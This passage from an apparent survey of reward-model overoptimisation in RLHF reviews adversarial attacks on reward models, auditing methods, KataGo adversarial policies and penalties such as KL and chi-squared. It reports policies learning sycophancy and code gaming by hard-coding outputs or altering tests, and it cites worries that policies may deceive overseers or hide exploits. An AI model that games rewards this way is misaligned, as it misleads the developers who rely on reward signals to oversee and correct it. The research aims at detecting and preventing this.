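The comparisons get harder as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues' final reward model correctly predicted 74% of human choices between responses from their early models, 70% for best-of-n responses and 67% for responses from RLHF policies. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right 81% of the time when annotators called one response significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they saw hardly any difference. Later rounds contain more of these close comparisons, so developers have to collect more labels to learn the same amount.

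Pooling comparisons from every round increases the computation needed to train the reward models. Four rounds of 1,000 comparisons require only 4,000 labels, but the four reward models train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, or 10,000 in total counting repeats.

A given number of labels improves the policy more when they are collected over many short rounds than over a few long ones, but retraining everything from scratch each round soon takes too much computation. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead update the existing reward model and policy after every 64 comparisons. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and simulated people's choices with a much larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a while, which they prevented by adding a small positive constant to every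 learning signal.

Most iterated RLHF relies on the policy's randomness to produce informative pairs of responses, which *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticises as inefficient. Asghari and colleagues also trained the reward model to estimate its uncertainty, and used those estimates to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their policy matched one trained in a single round on 200,000.

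A tenfold saving would make frequent rounds affordable for many developers. The projection that a million labels could do the work of a billion is far less certain, because it extends the trend well beyond the data. The same simulator supplied the labels and scored the finished policies, so a policy that exploited its errors would have counted as an improvement. The simulator also produced labels immediately, while human annotators would have to keep pace with the training run.

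Other methods update the reward model without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* pauses training at intervals and refits the reward model to the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. In its experiments, this raised the final reward above that of standard RLHF, which stopped improving early. However, reweighting relies on existing judgements, so if the policy discovers a kind of response that appears in none of the comparisons, there are no relevant examples to give more weight to.

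In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's *hidden states*, the internal values the policy computes as it processes a response. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model on pairs made from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating the first as preferred and the second as rejected. Another training term spreads out the scores when they bunch together. R2M updates only the scoring layer and the component that reads the hidden states, which keeps the extra computation small.

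The resulting policies scored better on the usual benchmarks. With one standard reinforcement learning algorithm, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%, and the model's answers became 8% shorter. On summaries of Reddit posts, a smaller model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose from 72.3% to 78.6% during the Llama run.

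The hidden states seem to account for much of this. When Huang and colleagues updated only the scoring layer, without using hidden states, the Llama model's win rate reached 31.0%. When they replaced the hidden states with random noise, it fell to 25.4%, lower than with a fixed reward model.

Huang and colleagues conclude that R2M lets a policy move further from its starting point without overoptimising. The benchmark scores support this for the runs they tried, but the scores compare finished policies and do not show where the gold reward would peak in a longer run. R2M also takes its labels from the reward model's own scores, so if the reward model rates a padded answer highest, R2M marks that answer as preferred and trains the reward model to favour it more strongly.

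## Training reward models against an attacker

Iterated RLHF corrects an exploit only after the policy has learned it. In adversarial training, developers look for exploits beforehand by training a second language model, the *attacker*, to write responses that the reward model overrates.

The idea is older than RLHF for language models. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues proposed searching for cases where a reward model and its human annotators disagree, but *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* points out that they never implemented it. By 2018, researchers had a fuller plan, in which an agent would learn to find the reward model's weaknesses and people would review its findings before adding them to the data. They worried that this would take more human labels than developers could afford.

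### Searching for disagreement

Alexander Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA avoid most of those labels with a method called Adv-RM, in which a second reward model stands in for the human reviewer. The attacker starts as an ordinary chat model with 8 billion parameters and trains by reinforcement learning. If r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack (the target) and r₂ is the score from the second model, the attacker's reward for a response is

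r₁ − λr₂, if r₁ is above the chat model's average score on that prompt

r₁ − C, otherwise

The constant C makes the second case always worse than the first, so the attacker has to meet the threshold on the target's score before anything else counts. Bukharin and colleagues put both scores on the same scale and set λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model matters far more than a high one from the target. With equal weights, the attacker could earn reward from responses that score well on both models, as long as the target's score is higher. In tests against a gold model, the attack succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 16% without the unequal weights and 0% without the threshold.

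Disagreement between reward models indicates poor quality only when it is extreme. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 on the chat model's ordinary responses, but −0.70 on the attacker's. Adv-RM therefore keeps only the attacks on which the reward models' disagreement is about two standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the attacker's response and a judge preferred the alternative. With four human annotators judging 50 samples per method, the success rates were 100%, 83% and 79%. Responses from a policy that had trained too long against the same reward models succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time, because many were good answers with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

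Each reward model had its own weakness. The smallest gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the mid-sized one to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked poorly or not at all on the others. Llama 405B, acting as judge, confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, far fewer than the human annotators did.

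Adv-RM repairs a reward model by adding about 1,000 attacks to the original preference data as rejected responses, each paired with an above-average response from the chat model. It then trains a new reward model from scratch and a new attacker against it. Nobody checks the added labels, and a minority of them could be wrong, judging by the human results. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

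After two rounds of Adv-RM, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality began to decline later. An ordinary run took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM trains another attacker for 192 GPU-hours and another reward model for 32, so two rounds bring the total to 672 GPU-hours, three times that of an ordinary run.

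### What "robust" means after the attack fails

A reward model that survives Adv-RM is robust only to attackers trained this way. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter reward models against several kinds of attack to test whether robustness to one protects against others. They note that nobody had tested Adv-RM's reward models on standard attacks.

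Most of the attacks start with a response that people rejected and edit it until the reward model scores it above the preferred response. The search tries 256 edits per step, keeping the most promising versions, for up to 512 steps. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score rises.

| Attack | Success against ordinary reward model | After training against token swaps | After combined training |
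|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and moved, doubled or deleted words | 93.3% | 73.7% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| Word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% |

Training against token swaps also helped against typos, but it did little to reduce the success of word swaps. Training against several attacks at once did little to reduce it either, though it raised the average number of steps that word swaps needed from 49 to 83. With a smaller search budget, the combined training would have looked much more protective. Tamber and colleagues warn that weak attacks can make a model seem more robust than it is, which is also a reason for caution when an attack fails after two rounds.

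These success rates overstate the danger in normal training, because an RLHF policy does not search through thousands of edits to one response. The defence also helped only modestly in normal training. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies and used a language model to judge them. Policies trained with the combined reward models won about 46% of comparisons against policies trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 39% to 43%. They also stayed closer to the reference policy.

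Adv-RM has a more specific weakness, which follows from its reward. With each score again written as U + b + eᵢ (true utility, shared error and the model's own error), the attacker's reward is

(1 − λ)(U + b) + e₁ − λe₂.

With λ at 10, the attacker's reward falls by nine points for each extra point that both models wrongly give a response. If the target model gives a piece of gibberish a score of 1 and the second model gives it −2, the attacker's reward is 1 + 20 = 21. If both models give a padded answer a score of 2, the reward is 2 − 20 = −18. Training therefore steers the attacker away from shared errors, which an ensemble cannot detect either. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

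### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the target unchanged and trains a small network, the Auditor, instead of using a second reward model. The Auditor learns to recognise exploits from the target's *activations*, the internal values the target computes just before producing its score. An exploit and a good answer may receive the same score but produce different activations.

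In the first stage, the Auditor trains against an attacker called the Hacker. The Auditor estimates the probability A that each response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is the response's score r plus 0.5 log A, minus a KL penalty that keeps its writing plausible. An A of 0.9 lowers the reward by only 0.05, while an A of 0.1 lowers it by 1.15. The Hacker therefore learns to find responses that get both a high score and a high A.

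The Auditor learns what good responses look like from those that people preferred, after Beigi and colleagues have checked them against measures of success for each task. Bad examples are harder to choose, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may really be good. The method ranks them by

suspicion = (1 − alignment) × excess.

Excess is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Alignment is 1 if moving from the rejected response to the Hacker's changes the activations in the same direction as moving to the preferred response, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker's responses score 1, 2 and 4, the excess is 2. The suspicion is then 0.2 if the alignment is 0.9, and 1.8 if the alignment is 0.1.

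In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed and an ordinary policy trains on the reward r × A^γ, with γ set to 2 for most tasks and 3 for code. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 good responses with 500 exploits that had similarly high scores, averaging 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ at 2, a confidence of 0.89 preserves 79% of the reward and a confidence of 0.21 preserves 4%. (This works only for positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

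The table gives the results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the tests. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Plain PPO | Adv-RM | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | Auditing |
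|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved on hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Auditing removed nearly all the sycophancy that PPO had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Code gaming fell by two thirds but remained almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning. The fourth column of results helps explain the improvement over Adv-RM. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses cut sycophancy by 4.5 points more than Adv-RM did, and using the Auditor instead cut it by another 6.7 points. For code gaming, the corresponding reductions were 4.1 and 13.9 points.

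Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share because they were trained on the same data. The Hacker can exploit such a bias because it doesn't need a second reward model to give the response a low score. But the Auditor still needs some evidence that the response is bad. For sycophancy and code, its good examples had passed checks for correctness. Such checks would be hard to provide for tone or tact. If people's own choices favour an exploit, the Auditor gives it a lower suspicion score because it matches the responses they preferred. Beigi and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

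Beigi and colleagues never trained a new attacker against the finished Auditor. The ordinary policy gains reward by raising the Auditor's confidence, but it is a weaker opponent than the Hacker. When they gave the Hacker the same reward as the ordinary policy, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, because the Hacker could then also gain reward by giving good answers. The results show that the Auditor can restrain an ordinary policy during a normal run, but not that it would withstand an attacker it had not trained against.

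Exploits also spread from one task to another. Training a Hacker only to game code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detection transferred less evenly. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut the average length of a policy's answers from 347 to 178 tokens, nearly as much as one trained on length. But it reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

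### What an equilibrium would mean

Adversarial training is a game between the attacker and the reward model. If L(r, a) is the average error that reward model r makes on the responses of attacker a, developers want to solve

min over r, max over a: L(r, a).

The goal is a reward model with the smallest possible error against the attacker that exploits it best. At an *equilibrium*, neither the reward model nor the attacker can do better by changing only its own strategy. Further training would then change nothing, but the attacker might still succeed fairly often. For instance, a small reward model that cannot follow a proof will accept some false proofs at any equilibrium.

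Training the attacker and the reward model in turns may produce a cycle that never makes the reward model more robust overall. Suppose the attacker can use padding, flattery or false confidence, and the reward model has just learned to penalise padding. The attacker switches to flattery. If the next reward model trains only on flattery, it may stop penalising padding, and the attacker can go back to that.

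Replaying old attacks can break this loop, because the reward model then has to resist a mixture of everything the attacker has tried. Game theorists call a similar procedure *fictitious play*, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past behaviour. Adv-RM keeps the attacks from earlier rounds in its data. Beigi and colleagues store up to 1,000 of the Hacker's responses, prioritising those that still fool the Auditor. When they reduced the store to 250, sycophancy in the final policy rose from 36.4% to 40.7% and code gaming from 18.4% to 25.0%.

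*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) adapts the game to process reward models, which score individual steps of a solution. A generator learns to turn correct steps of mathematical reasoning into wrong ones. It gets 1 point for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for one that the reward model catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model gains a point for each correct verdict and loses one for each mistake. A program decides whether a step is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from the current generator and its earlier versions.

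Juneja and colleagues prove that this game has at least one equilibrium if both sides can choose any possible strategy. They also argue that penalties for drifting from the starting models make training converge quickly to an equilibrium. Their argument relies on each side having a single best reply to the other, but this does not guarantee convergence in every game of this kind. The penalties would also have to outweigh the effect of each side's changes on the other. Neither result applies directly to neural networks, whose weights may be unable to represent the equilibrium strategies. Juneja and colleagues say they do not claim to have found an equilibrium.

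The training was still useful. Juneja and colleagues report that four language models guided by the reward model scored an average of 3.4 points higher on mathematics benchmarks than with the best earlier process reward model, though the individual scores they list imply about 2.3 points if every benchmark counts equally. Reinforcement learning with the reward model also raised a 12-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% for the earlier reward model and 80.0% for a reward based only on final answers. These problems have known answers, so the policy could not have achieved this gain by fooling a judge.

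### Shared blind spots

The generator's errors became subtler during training. On a dice problem, it at first miscounted the odd faces and later averaged probabilities without the necessary weights. But the reward model still accepted solutions that used a theorem without meeting its conditions, such as one that applied a test for alternating series to a series that did not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator struggled to produce such errors, so the reward model had few chances to learn from them.

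The attacker and the reward model can have a *shared blind spot*. If the attacker never tries an exploit, it cannot learn that the exploit earns high reward, and the reward model gets no example that would correct its error. Both can then stop changing while the exploit remains available. The training curves look the same as they would if training had succeeded, since the attacker fails and the reward model makes few errors. A more capable policy, or one that starts from a different model, may still find the exploit.

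A stronger attacker makes such blind spots less likely. Juneja and colleagues found that enlarging the generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters helped more than enlarging the reward model by the same amount. Varying the attackers' starting points and goals should also help, because attackers trained in the same way may all get stuck on the same kind of attack, as happened in an attempt to defend a program that plays the board game Go.

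### The argument from Go

FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, made a general case against counting on reward models to be robust in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). To the institute's knowledge, no machine learning system that solves a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Image classifiers were still vulnerable nearly a decade after researchers first described attacks on them. One of the best defences guaranteed 77.8% accuracy against tiny changes to an image, but only 54.6% against changes three times as large, which people still could not see. RLHF looked especially risky because it rewards the policy for exploiting the reward model, while a policy that imitates people has much less incentive to do so.

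Very capable systems can still be fooled, although one natural reply in 2023 was that greater capability would make this harder. Go was a good test because the best programs were far stronger than any human, the rules limited an attacker's moves, and every game had a clear result. In 2022, researchers trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of its groups, then captured the ring. It otherwise played so badly that it lost to human amateurs.

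KataGo's developer began adding positions with such rings to its training in December 2022, and KataGo learned to beat the original attacker. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that after further training against the updated KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games. The attacker needed more computation for each point of win rate than it would against an undefended program, so a much larger amount of adversarial training might still have made attacks impractical.

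Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more intensive defences, including one in which they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds, keeping games against earlier attackers in KataGo's training data. The final version of KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against. They then trained a new attacker against it, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo. The new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo's search examined 512 positions per move, again by capturing a ring. It won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, so the defence had some value. But the ninth attacker in the original series still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

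Some intermediate versions of KataGo had seemed robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly, but the ninth attacker beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training, and that KataGo had not been any more robust in those rounds. Similarly, when Adv-RM's attack stops working after two rounds, the attacker could be stuck and the reward model no more robust than before. Only a different attacker or a much longer search could rule out that possibility.

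Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer did not help either. The new program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an attacker that had adapted to it. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, and for defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning.

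### Updating the reward model during training

The second suggestion matches the main reply to FAR.AI's argument. A KataGo attacker could train against a fixed opponent for as long as it needed, but developers do not have to let a policy do the same to a reward model. In iterated RLHF, the reward model only has to be accurate on responses the policy can reach before the next correction. It can have many exploits elsewhere without harming the policy, which is the product developers deploy.

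This reply is a good one for recent chat models, which already behave well after modest amounts of reinforcement learning. It is less convincing when a policy needs long training to learn something new, because people may not be able to supply judgements quickly enough. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that human corrections during training reduce exploitation, but warns that the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to deceive those people. Adversarial training could help with the first problem by finding some of the exploits before the policy does, but not with the second if its labels come from people who make the same mistakes.

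A correction to the reward model may also come too late to undo what the policy has learned. Once training has rewarded an exploit, penalising it might remove the behaviour or teach the policy to hide it better. Developers could avoid this risk by restoring the policy to its last saved version whenever people discover an exploit, then repeating the training with the corrected reward model. The final policy would never have been rewarded for any exploit that people caught, but each discovery would require extra compute to repeat the steps since the last save.

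## Conservative objectives

Developers can't repair every error in a reward model, so they use conservative objectives to limit how much the policy can gain from the errors that remain. The simplest is the KL penalty, and most others are designed to fix its weaknesses.

### What the KL penalty does

For a single prompt, the standard objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

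where the sums run over all possible responses y. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise this total. That is only possible if

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

has the same value for every response. Solving for π(y), and requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, gives the exact solution mentioned earlier:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

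With a large β the policy stays close to the reference policy, and with a small one it concentrates on the highest-scoring responses.

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in 2022 with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL divergence, whatever the value of β. A larger β made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so it had the same effect on gold reward as *early stopping*, or ending the run before quality falls. At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies earned a higher proxy reward with no measurable gain in gold reward. Perhaps the penalty discouraged changes that moved the policy without raising its proxy reward, but not the exploits, which did raise it.

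Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. That limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why.

### Rare responses and extreme errors

The closed-form solution shows how the penalty can fail. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response a probability of 0.0001, and the reward model overrates it by one point, scoring it 1 and everything else 0. With β at 0.1, the bad response has a weight of 0.0001 × e^10, or 2.20, and all other responses together have a weight of 0.9999. The best policy under the KL penalty therefore gives the bad response 2.20 / 3.20 of the probability, or about 69%.

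This policy is only 5.7 nats from the reference policy, slightly closer than best-of-n with a thousand samples. It incurs a penalty of 0.57 and gains 0.69 in proxy reward. Doubling β to 0.2 would cut the bad response's share to 1.5%, but a developer would have no reason to, because an error on one response in ten thousand is unlikely to appear in any accuracy test.

The error in this example was only one point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when errors can be arbitrarily large. The outcome depends on whether the error distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If it is, a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

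If the chance of a score above t is 1/t² under the reference policy, a policy that raises this chance to 10/t gains about 20 points of average score, because scores above t average 2t. With t at 1,000, the new policy gives such a response 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.08 nats. With t at a million, it does so once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is only 0.00015 nats for the same 20-point gain. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, raising it to 10/t would gain about 10 points and produce a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

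When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, nearly all of the policy's responses stay the same, so their average quality barely changes while the average score rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the KL penalty raises utility without limit, provided utility has no upper bound.

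To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous because one outlier might indicate a heavy tail. The team also searched for strings that the larger model scored very highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would move a policy about 13 nats from the original, while raising its average score by only about 0.02.

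Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. If that is right, heavy tails do not explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on the quality of the answer. For example, a reward model might score excellent answers exactly but mediocre ones with a lot of noise. The highest scores would then go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors, even though the errors average to zero.

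Bounding the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, and Wang and colleagues list it among the current defences. A bound would not have helped with the bad response above, because its score was only 1.

### A penalty that grows faster

The KL penalty is weak against rare responses because it grows only with the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. A *chi-squared* penalty uses the square instead:

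(β/2) Σ π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²

The best policy is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β),

where r̄ is the reference policy's average score. (If this makes any probability negative, the policy sets it to zero and the others adjust.) In the example, the bad response becomes 11 times as likely as before instead of almost 7,000 times, so its probability is about 0.11% instead of 69%.

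The chi-squared penalty also has a direct connection to reward model errors. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses, and let D be the sum in the penalty, without the factor β/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, implies that the policy's average error can exceed the reference policy's by at most

√D · ε.

In the example, ε is 0.01. The bound is 0.69 for the KL policy and 0.001 for the chi-squared policy, and the actual increase matches the bound in both cases. Unlike a limit on KL divergence, a limit on D therefore bounds how much the policy can gain from errors of any kind, as long as the errors are small on average over the reward model's training distribution.

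For this reason, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. It adds that comparing response probabilities will probably not be enough for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Their penalty should compare how often the two policies reach each situation, since a small change in an early choice can lead to very different situations later.

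### Optimising the worst plausible reward

Theorists call the more general principle *pessimism*. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, so a pessimistic developer chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. The reward model in the earlier example was trained on answers of 50 to 300 words, and its data is consistent with quality rising, levelling off or falling beyond 300 words. An ordinary reward model fits one of these patterns, perhaps the continued rise. A pessimistic objective scores a 600-word answer as if quality fell, so the policy stays at about 300 words.

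Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turn this into a game in which the policy π tries to raise the following quantity and an adversary chooses the reward function r to lower it:

η · [E_π(r) − E_base(r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r)

L(r) measures how badly r fits people's choices, so it penalizes the adversary for contradicting the data. The coefficient η sets the weight of the policy's score relative to this fit. E_base(r) is the average reward of baseline responses, which in the experiments were the responses people had preferred. Subtracting it prevents the adversary from gaining by lowering every score by the same amount.

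Training a language model against an adversary like this would be difficult, but Liu and colleagues show that it isn't necessary. Under certain conditions the order of play does not matter, so the adversary can choose r first. The best policy for that r is the closed-form solution above, and the maximum of E_π(r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) is β log Z. Writing r in terms of the policy, as DPO does, makes the log Z terms cancel and leaves

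DPO loss − ηβ · (average of log π(y) over the baseline responses).

The added term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the responses people preferred. Developers had already combined it with DPO, and this derivation explains why it might reduce overoptimisation. The adversary can assign a low reward to anything the data barely cover, so the safest policy keeps producing responses that people are known to like.

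Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and people preferred the first to the second in the only comparison. A policy trained with plain DPO may still give the third response half the time, but a policy trained with the supervised term added gives only the first.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters. During training, the preferred responses kept a notably higher probability than under plain DPO, which tends to lower it. The gains in quality were small. GPT-4 chose the new policies over the DPO policies in 56% and 54% of comparisons. With 150 comparisons for each model, these differences could easily be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

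*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies the same principle to the reward model. The method trains the reward model to give low scores to a policy's responses while predicting people's choices as well as possible. During this training, the policy comes from *rejection sampling*, which selects among several responses by their scores.

### Why the data need to cover only one good policy

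Liu and colleagues' derivation assumes a kind of convexity, meaning that for any two reward functions the adversary might choose, it can also choose another that serves it at least as well as a mixture of the two. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that language models do not satisfy this condition, and prove that without it DPO with a supervised term can still overoptimise. Their alternative, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's usual KL penalty.

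The mixture is necessary because DPO infers each response's reward from its probability, which works only if no probability is zero. A chi-squared penalty alone can reduce probabilities to zero, and adding the KL penalty keeps them positive. In the code, this means replacing log ρ with ρ + log ρ, where ρ is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The KL penalty can have a very small weight without weakening the guarantee.

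One of Huang and colleagues' examples has a safe answer with a true reward of 0.5, which the reference policy gives half the time. Two rare answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, and all other answers have a reward of 0. If each rare answer has a probability of 0.0005, there is a 14% chance that a thousand comparisons include neither. The data then don't show which rare answer is good. If the reward model scores the wrong one as good and β is 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty gives that worthless answer 96% of the time. The best policy under the mixed penalty gives it 0.5% of the time and almost always gives the safe answer. Raising β to 0.15 makes the KL policy give the safe answer 94% of the time, but even with the best β, it approaches the safe answer's reward far more slowly than the mixed-penalty policy as data accumulate.

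The data in this example cover the safe answer well and the rare answers not at all, and the guarantee for χPO requires no more than that. A simplified version of the argument uses the bound from the previous section. Moving away from the reference policy can inflate the learned policy's score by at most √D · ε, but it costs (β/2)D in penalty. The difference between the two never exceeds

ε² / (2β),

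however large D becomes. The policy therefore cannot profit much from errors on unfamiliar responses, even if nobody has labelled any of them. The only other loss comes from underrating the good policy that a developer hopes to match, or from penalising it too heavily, and both depend on that policy's own D. If the data cover one good policy well, χPO comes close to it. Plain DPO has no such protection, so a similar guarantee for it requires data that cover every policy that training might produce.

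The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and requires enough data to make ε small. The bound on the remaining loss grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The guarantee does not cover errors shared by the people who supplied the comparisons.

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's summaries.

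| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of the two methods were almost identical. χPO did better when β was too small or training went on too long, although its win rate also dropped after four passes at the larger β. That is a considerable benefit for a developer who does not know the right settings. But the experiment did not include reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, where policies usually move much further.

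### Stopping each reward at a threshold

Developers often combine several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality, and each may stop being useful at a different score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) give each model a threshold, the score beyond which increases no longer improve the response. Training aims to reach the thresholds without exceeding them.

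The method does this with *Lagrange multipliers*, weights that change during training. If the policy is below the threshold for helpfulness, the weight on helpfulness rises. Once the policy passes the threshold, the weight falls, so the policy has less and less reason to raise that score further. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that correlations between the reward models significantly affect where the thresholds lie, so developers can't simply measure each threshold in a separate run and combine the results.

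The main difficulty is finding the thresholds. To use the method as a baseline, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained policies without a KL penalty and plotted their scores against a gold model to see where quality began to fall. It repeated this several times and used the most cautious result. Moskovitz and colleagues can search for the thresholds within a single run, but they still need some measure of true quality to judge which thresholds are better.

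Some constraints do not defend against exploitation. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises a learned safety score while keeping a learned helpfulness score above a minimum. In its experiment, safety rose from −1.90 to −1.60 and helpfulness from −0.89 to the required −0.65. The constraint prevents the policy from sacrificing helpfulness for safety, but it would not stop a policy from reaching the minimum by exploiting the helpfulness model.

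### Discounting scores that could easily change sign

A penalty on distance treats all unfamiliar responses alike, even if the reward model scores some of them correctly. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead judge how far to trust each score. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt. Each response's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. An error that changes the sign of the advantage pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

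The method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign. If A is the advantage, h the reward model's internal representation of the response, and h̄ the group's average representation, this distance is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

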